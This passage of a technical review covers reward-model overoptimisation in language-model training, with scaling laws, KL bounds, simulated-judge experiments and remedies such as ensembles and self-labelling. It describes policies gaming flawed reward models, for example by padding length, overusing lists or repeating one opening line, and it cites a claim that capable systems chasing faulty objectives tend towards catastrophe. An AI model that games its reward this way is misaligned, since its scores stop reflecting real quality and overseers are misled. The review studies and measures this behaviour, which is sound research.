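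Finally, several proofs assume that training finds the policy with the highest objective. A real run might never sample the rare answer with the worst error, and it might fail to find the best answer for reasons that the average error doesn't capture. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses runs in which the policy settles on a mediocre answer. Once it gives that answer almost every time, its samples all earn nearly the same score, which leaves little difference to learn from. The paper proves that this can delay reaching the best answer for arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would avoid the delay, while one that gave a poor answer a mediocre score could cause it. Two reward models with equally large errors can therefore produce very different policies.

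## Simulated judges: when true quality starts to fall

Paying people to grade a policy at dozens of stages of training is expensive, so researchers who study overoptimisation often use a large reward model instead. They freeze this model, treat its scores as the gold reward and use it to label pairs of answers. They train smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels and then optimise a policy against one of the proxies. Because the gold model can score any number of answers, they can measure quality, as the experiment defines it, at every level of optimisation.

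The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. It always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers then shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward so that its standard deviation was one.

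One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 sampled answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes that scored well on both measures. Results for single prompts are erratic in this way, and the trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

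### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers plot such averages against the KL divergence from the reference policy, which measures how much selection has changed the distribution of answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which a system keeps sampling until an answer falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability, so requiring an answer from the top 1% gives a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

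Best-of-n sampling is less strict, because the best of 100 answers may not be in the top 1%. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that a given answer outscores. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

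For $n=16$ this is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.84 nats. The table also gives the square root of the divergence, which Gao and colleagues use to measure distance, and the chance that the selected answer outscores one new sample.

| Samples, $n$ | KL divergence, nats | Square root, $d$ | Chance of outscoring a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
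| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 | 99.99% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | over 99.99% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. No matter how many samples the system takes, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the system always gives the better output. The formula gives 1.84 at 16 samples and grows without limit. It is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the samples. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) concludes that language models come close to this case, since any particular response has a tiny probability. But for yes-or-no questions,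 the formula can greatly overstate the divergence.

### Curves that rise, peak and fall

Gao and colleagues found that a different formula fitted the gold reward for each method of optimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, $a$ is the initial slope and $b$ determines how quickly the curve bends down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-n, where the gold reward is $a^2/(4b)$, and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning, where the gold reward is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

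With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, values chosen only for illustration, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The policy is then one standard deviation better than the initial policy. By $d=4$, or 16 nats, the gain is gone. A better proxy with half the $b$ would double the height of the peak and move it to 16 nats. But best-of-n would need about 24 million samples to reach that peak, so in practice a developer would run out of computing power before the gold reward fell. For reinforcement learning with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 at about 7.4 nats, and the gain disappears at about 55 nats.

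Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it can't hold near the start of training, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

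KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n did before reaching the same gold reward, and before overoptimising. Some of that movement is probably unrelated to the reward, since a policy can change its wording without changing either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

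Locating a peak requires the gold reward, which a developer outside a simulation doesn't have. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the expected true reward has at most one peak as the number of samples grows, so a search can stop once true reward no longer rises. But the paper's method for setting the number of samples must first be calibrated once on answers whose true reward is known, so a developer still needs some trusted judgements.

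### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain the falling part of the curve, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem on light-tailed errors already suggests. If the error is independent of quality and both follow normal distributions, answers that score $s$ points above average have a true quality that is on average

$$s\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

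points above average. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Half of the apparent gain is false, but the other half is real, and pushing the score higher still improves the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be at work, because their gold reward fell.

They attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For example, a proxy that rewards length can push answers past the point where longer is better. In other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, they saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. If this explanation is right, $b$ measures how badly the proxy extrapolates.

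### The effects of proxy size, labels and policy size

Larger proxies gave better results, and the improvement was regular enough to predict. With 90,000 training comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, both constants for best-of-n varied roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ worked for every proxy, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew.

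More labels helped too, though Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the constants. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A proxy that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The gold reward after optimisation followed the same pattern.

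Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The comparison covers only two policies, so it's weak evidence about larger ones.

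### A penalty that works like stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty produced no measurable gain in gold reward at a given divergence, although the bounds in the theory section give the penalty an important protective role. They ran reinforcement learning with several penalty strengths, and the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a point that an unpenalised run would have passed through, so a developer could have got the same gold reward by ending the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence. The researchers warn that the gold reward finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which provides some restraint even without an explicit penalty.

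*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that the problem is one of principle, because a developer who stays close to the reference policy is still maximising a faulty proxy. The paper adds that some recent large-scale training for reasoning omits the penalty for moving away from that policy, in one case with rewards from fixed rules.

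The choice of reference policy may matter more than the strength of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest trained policy works better than weakening the penalty from the start. According to the paper, this is because the penalty then keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was last found to be reliable.

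### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias published an answer in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, which reduces the problem to choosing one item from a large set using some comparisons.

The stock consists of all possible answers to all prompts. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability $p$, and the policy must choose a suitable one. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The informed policy also sees the results of $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, which someone picked before knowing the prompt or any of the rewards. Its gain, $\Delta$,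 is the amount by which its average reward exceeds $\mu$, and its KL divergence from the base policy may be at most $K$. Aouad and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the number of comparisons. For the KL budget it uses a general inequality from information theory. Take any quantity $f$ that depends on the chosen answer. Its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence from the old policy plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Aouad and colleagues set $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Under the base policy, $R$ is just a draw from the normal distribution, for which the logarithm is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. The inequality then reads $t\Delta\le K+t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

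$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can choose the $t$ that minimizes the right-hand side. Setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the number of comparisons, the proof starts from the fact that an answer nobody compared has an expected reward of $\mu$, whatever the labels show about other answers. Choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of $Z$, the largest excess over $\mu$ among answers that appear in a comparison and suit the prompt, or zero if none is above average. There are at most $2M$ answers in $M$ comparisons, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. Now $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those answers, because a maximum of positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking averages,

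$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ}\le 1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}Z}$ obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ turns it into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits apply, so the smaller one binds. Label noise doesn't affect the argument.

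The KL budget should therefore grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one lets the policy move further without learning anything more from them. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should grow by about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, whose divergence is close to $\log n-1$, that means drawing about ten times as many samples.

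If $p$ is 0.001, for example, the limit on the gain is about 3.58 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and about 4.17 with 3 million. A tenfold increase in labelling raises the limit by about 17%, while the matching number of samples for best-of-n rises from about 1,600 to about 16,000.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes close to the limit. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair once, which is 774 answers for 300,000 comparisons. Exact labels then reveal the full ranking. With noisy labels, each answer's score is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. For large budgets, the gain approaches at least $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit. The guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4. With $p=0.001$, that takes 8 million comparisons, so the 17% figure describes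 a rise in the upper limit and doesn't predict what a particular policy would gain.

The theorem explains why gains run out but not why quality falls. Its proxy assigns each answer its expected gold reward given the labels, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward. Optimising this proxy too hard would bring no further gain but do no harm. Real reward models make systematic errors, which turn the plateau into a decline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a closely related set-up to prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed but faulty objective tends towards catastrophic outcomes, and that limiting its capability by the right amount yields valuable ones.

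The model's least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers about red wine stains gives no information about a third answer that differs by one word. Real reward models generalise to similar answers, but the theory represents this only through $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well labels carry over between prompts.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge

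Aouad and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer and larger models. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, another Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot-comparison site. About a third of the prompts concerned programming. Splitting each prompt's answers into 300 pairs gave 300,000 comparisons.

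Proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers varied $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached. They fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$, then repeated the fit with $\log M$, $\sqrt M$ and $M$. For exact labels and the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\log M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt M$ 80.3% and $M$ 57.1%. One smooth curve fitted the whole range, including training sets smaller than the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn anything.

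Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with a stand-in for reinforcement learning. They weighted each of the 8,192 answers by the exponential of its proxy reward, which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty, and varied the strength of the weighting. They also drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 comparisons. The table gives the share of variation that each formula explained under this weighting.

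| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 99.1% | 98.8% | 79.5% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 94.7% | 94.9% | 76.7% | 52.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 95.3% | 94.8% | 73.4% | 50.2% |
| 4 billion, exact | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The test clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over a plain logarithm is much weaker. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a statistical test could not distinguish the two, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better only for the larger proxies with exact labels.

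The choice between those two formulas makes little difference to a developer deciding how many labels to buy. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing to 3 million adds 30% of the gain between those points under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 37% under $\log M$. A $\sqrt M$ curve through the same points would add more than twice the gain between 600 and 300,000.

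Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the fit. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons for each, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels. Earlier theory suggests that adding prompts and adding answers per prompt help by different amounts. More importantly, they trained no policy in the experiment. Both methods chose among 8,192 answers generated by the reference policy, which exposed the proxies to far less distribution shift than reinforcement learning can cause.

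### When the policy itself changes

A month later, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) filled part of that gap with experiments on trained policies. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained to write short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. The proxies, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, picked the better of two stories instead of scoring each one, and some wrote out their reasoning first. At each step the policy wrote two new stories per prompt, the proxy picked one, and a DPO update made that story more likely.

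The gold rating rose and then fell in several of these runs. In one, a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before judging was used to train a policy of the same size. The policy's rating peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer the peak version's story to the final version's about 85% of the time. By that step, the policy was also rated below the 542 points of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf proxy that had not been trained on the gold labels.

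Under proxies that reasoned, true quality began to fall sooner for larger policies. The two smallest policies were still near their peaks at the end of the recorded run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than after equal numbers of steps, so their results don't contradict this. A developer who trains a large policy for the number of steps that suited a small one could train past the peak.

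Larger proxies again helped. With a policy of 4 billion parameters and proxies that gave only a verdict, the largest proxy, at 14 billion, produced the best results. A weaker penalty also helped. As the coefficient $\beta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from about 360 to about 1,120, and the proxy rating rose with it. Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty resembles early stopping would explain this if the runs with strong penalties had stopped well short of the peak.

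### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Dropping the reward model and its scored samples doesn't prevent the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters directly on 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4, the gold judge, compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

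The models' win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. In DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so this advantage of size agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for larger proxy reward models.

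There is no separate reward model here to cause the problem. Rafailov and colleagues point to the weakness in Song and colleagues' three-answer example, where DPO could favour an answer that no judge had seen. The policy's implied rewards were slightly wrong in that example, but Rafailov and colleagues show that even a policy with the lowest possible loss can favour such an answer. If two labels contradict each other, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse, the loss is lowest when the policy gives each answer half the time, but it is equally low when the policy always gives a third answer that appears in no pair.

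### A judge that is itself a model

All of these curves measure agreement with a model. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up can't capture another source of overoptimisation, the difference between the labels and what people want. A labeller may choose an answer that only appears to be right, and a policy can learn to produce such answers. The set-up is closer to RLAIF than to training on human feedback, because a model also supplies the labels in RLAIF, but it still can't measure the AI judge's errors.

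The gold reward can also miss errors that the gold model and the proxy share. If both score ornate prose too highly, a policy that starts writing ornately will score higher on both, and the experiment will record an improvement. Gao and colleagues built both kinds of model on GPT-3 and list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by pairing a Llama-based judge with Qwen3 proxies, though models from different families may still have learned similar preferences from similar text.

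Raychev and colleagues found signs of this kind of blindness. At the peak of one run with 4-billion-parameter models, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line, but the gold judge still rated the policy highly because it compares stories for one prompt at a time. The judge had also agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. It rated the best policies trained by verdict-only proxies clearly higher than the best ones trained by the other kind of proxy. When the researchers had a larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare the two groups, it preferred the verdict-only group's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

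## Controlled tests of remedies: ensembles, conservatism and retraining

More labels reduce overoptimisation but cost money, so most remedies try to make better use of existing labels. A developer can train several reward models on the same labels, start from a cautious policy, or have a reward model label new answers and then train it further on those labels. None of these methods adds information about what the judge prefers, which can only come from asking the judge again.

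### Several reward models instead of one

Two reward models trained on the same labels usually give similar scores to answers that resemble the labelled ones. Their scores for unusual answers may differ, because many scoring rules fit the labels equally well. Developers can combine the scores of several such models, called an ensemble, in the hope that when one model scores an answer too highly, the others won't.

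Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ models give an answer:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{charged}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

$R_{\text{charged}}$ subtracts a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores and scaled by $\lambda$. Suppose five models score both answer B about the wine stain and a page-long answer that one of them badly overrates.

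| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus charge ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Page-long answer | 5.0, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Averaging the scores still selects the page-long answer, because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. Taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement both select B. These methods are practical forms of pessimism, since they mark down answers whose quality remains uncertain given the labels.

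Combining scores only works if they share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set. If one member scored every answer to the wine-stain question 10 points lower than the others did, it would always supply the lowest score, and the other four would have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero.

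Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters as a simulated judge. They ran the experiment both with its exact labels and with a quarter of them reversed to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

In best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were exact, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models did not.

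In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then performed markedly worse. Coste and colleagues also found that, during training on noisy labels, disagreement among ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised their mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for disagreement. A policy trained on the mean was therefore drifting towards answers that some members overrated. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

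### Errors that every member shares

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether that made them too similar. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds. They then trained five reward models from each language model for each task, which gave them 25 per task and size. Their main tests used human preference labels.

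The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out labels. The largest ones predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to select the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to score each other's top choices highly, including the overrated ones.

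Eisenstein and colleagues found that more diverse ensembles selected better summaries, as judged by a larger reward model that compared them with ordinary summaries from the reference policy. Summaries picked by a single model won 85.3% of the time on average, those picked by five models from one pretraining run won 87.3%, and those picked by five models from different pretraining runs won 90%. This last ensemble takes a lot of compute to build because each member requires its own pretraining.

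Even in these ensembles, the members shared errors. In the labelled dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the most diverse kind of ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes few specific statements contains few errors. Every member gave these habits high scores, so penalizing disagreement between members did not discourage them.

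Averaging reward models cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. A single model's error then has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and averaging a thousand reduces it to just over 1. Penalising disagreement doesn't correct the shared part either, because disagreement reveals only the models' individual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs far from the labelled data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Length is a likely example, since the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones.

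They also found that the amount of reward hacking an experiment detects depends on the evaluator. A separate language model that had never seen the preference labels revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model trained on the same labels. Coste and colleagues' more favourable results may partly reflect their simulated judge, whose preferences may have been easier for the proxies to imitate than people's.

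Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. The survey of earlier research in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which small trainable add-ons to a shared network worked better than separate scoring layers. It also describes averaging several models' parameters into one model, which takes no more computation to run than a single reward model. All these designs save computation by sharing a pretrained network, so, judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence, they should also share more of its errors.

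### A cautious starting policy

Another way to reuse old labels is to make the policy more conservative before reinforcement learning against the reward model. Developers often train a policy on preference pairs with DPO first, and a high $\beta$ in that stage keeps it close to the reference policy. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative policies exploited the reward model sooner and did more damage, even though staying close to the reference policy ought to keep a policy's answers within the range that the reward model can score.

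Sahoo and colleagues trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same preference data, with $\beta$ at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. To compare this score with the share of correct answers, they divided each measure by its starting value, subtracted the second from the first, and added up the positive differences over the run. They call this total "hacking damage".

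| $\beta$ in preference training | Hacking damage | Average disagreement among reward models | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | latest |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | middle |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | earliest |

Sahoo and colleagues argue that strong conservatism concentrates the policy's probability on a narrow range of answers, which leaves it less variety to explore and makes the reward models disagree more about those answers. In their account, reinforcement learning then quickly finds answers that some of the models score too highly, which raises the average. To recommend a setting, they fitted a curve of the form $a\beta^b+c$ to the three damage totals. They placed the optimum at $\beta=1.082$, where the curve reaches one and a half times its lowest value.

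The evidence for all this is thin. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three points. The factor of one and a half is arbitrary. Three unrelated numbers would also be in increasing order one time in six by chance. The penalty during reinforcement learning also grew with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in more than their starting policies.

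The first step in the paper's argument is the weakest. Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions. The paper's text concludes that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its derivation shows the opposite. The wine-stain example agrees with the derivation, since a high $\beta$ spread probability across all four answers, while a low one gave answer B nearly all of it.

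The damage measure has problems too. The difference between proxy and true performance was negative for most of the training, and at the lowest $\beta$ it fell to around minus 3 million. A swing that large suggests division by a starting value close to zero, which would make the totals for different policies incomparable. The study gives a reason to test whether a conservative start is safe instead of assuming it, but it doesn't support using 1.082 as a setting elsewhere.

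### Best and worst of 64

A reward model can also label new answers and then train on its own labels, an old machine-learning technique called self-training. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) found that this can help a good deal if the model labels only the easiest pairs. The gain is surprising because the model could already produce those labels before the extra training.

For Reddit summaries, they first use half of a dataset of human preferences to train a base model that compares two summaries side by side and picks the better one. For each remaining post, the policy writes 64 summaries, and the base model runs a knockout tournament among them. Winners keep meeting winners until one summary is left, and losers keep meeting losers until one is left. This takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 2,016. The overall winner and loser form a new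 preference pair, and the other 62 summaries go unused. They then train a new reward model, which scores one summary at a time, on an equal mixture of human and synthetic pairs.

Pace and colleagues compared this with other uses of the same base labels. In the table, accuracy is how often a reward model's choices matched held-out human choices. For the win rate, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate model trained on held-out human preferences compared that summary with one ordinary summary.

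| Training pairs for the reward model | Accuracy | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs of the policy's summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best and random summary | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best and worst summary | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs made the reward model slightly worse, because the base model mislabelled many pairs of similar quality. Pairing the best summary with the worst leaves few such pairs. Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, then with unlimited samples a judge agrees with the new label with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$. A pair on which the judge is certain has a predicted probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the chosen pair's is at least as high because it is the highest of any pair. The true probability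 can be lower than the prediction by up to $\varepsilon$, which gives the bound of $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, at least 80% of labels are right. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than chance.

The new pairs help for two further reasons. They consist of the policy's own summaries, so the reward model trains on the kind of text it will later score. Many of the summaries that people had compared were written by other systems. The base model was also more accurate to begin with than the reward model it helps train. It was 72.5% accurate when it compared two summaries side by side, the same as the new reward model, so some of the gain came from transferring the base model's skill into a form that reinforcement learning can use.

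Pace and colleagues report that synthetic pairs helped at least as much as an equal number of additional human pairs. Doubling the human data typically raises accuracy by about 1 point, while their method raised it by up to 2.3 points. But the additional human pairs came from the original dataset, and the synthetic pairs were the policy's own answers, labeled by machine. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much human labels on the policy's own answers would have added.

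### How self-labelling entrenches an error

The same selection that makes the labels accurate can strengthen a bias. Suppose a base model's score is the sum of true quality and a preference for headings, which vary independently and by equal amounts. When it labels random pairs, it picks the better answer 75% of the time. Among 64 samples, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers differ in quality by about 3.3 standard deviations on average, so more than 99% of the new labels are correct. But the winner also exceeds the loser in headings by the same average margin. Almost every pair therefore trains the next reward model to value headings as much as quality.

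Checking label accuracy would not reveal this. Pace and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule it out either, because a model with such a bias could have a large maximum error over all pairs. They warn that sampling many answers could exploit the base model's errors, though they saw no sign of this with up to 64 answers. When they repeated the procedure on the newly trained policy's answers, agreement with held-out human choices fell back somewhat, while the win rate of the selected summaries kept rising. They attribute this to the reward model specialising in the policy's high-scoring answers, but a drift towards preferences shared by the reward model and the evaluator could produce the same pattern.

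### A policy that grades itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate reward model. Llama 2 70B both wrote the answers and graded them out of five against written criteria. The researchers first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, chosen because the grades agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades, then used DPO to train the model on about 4,000 such pairs. The improved model produced about 7,000 more pairs for another round.

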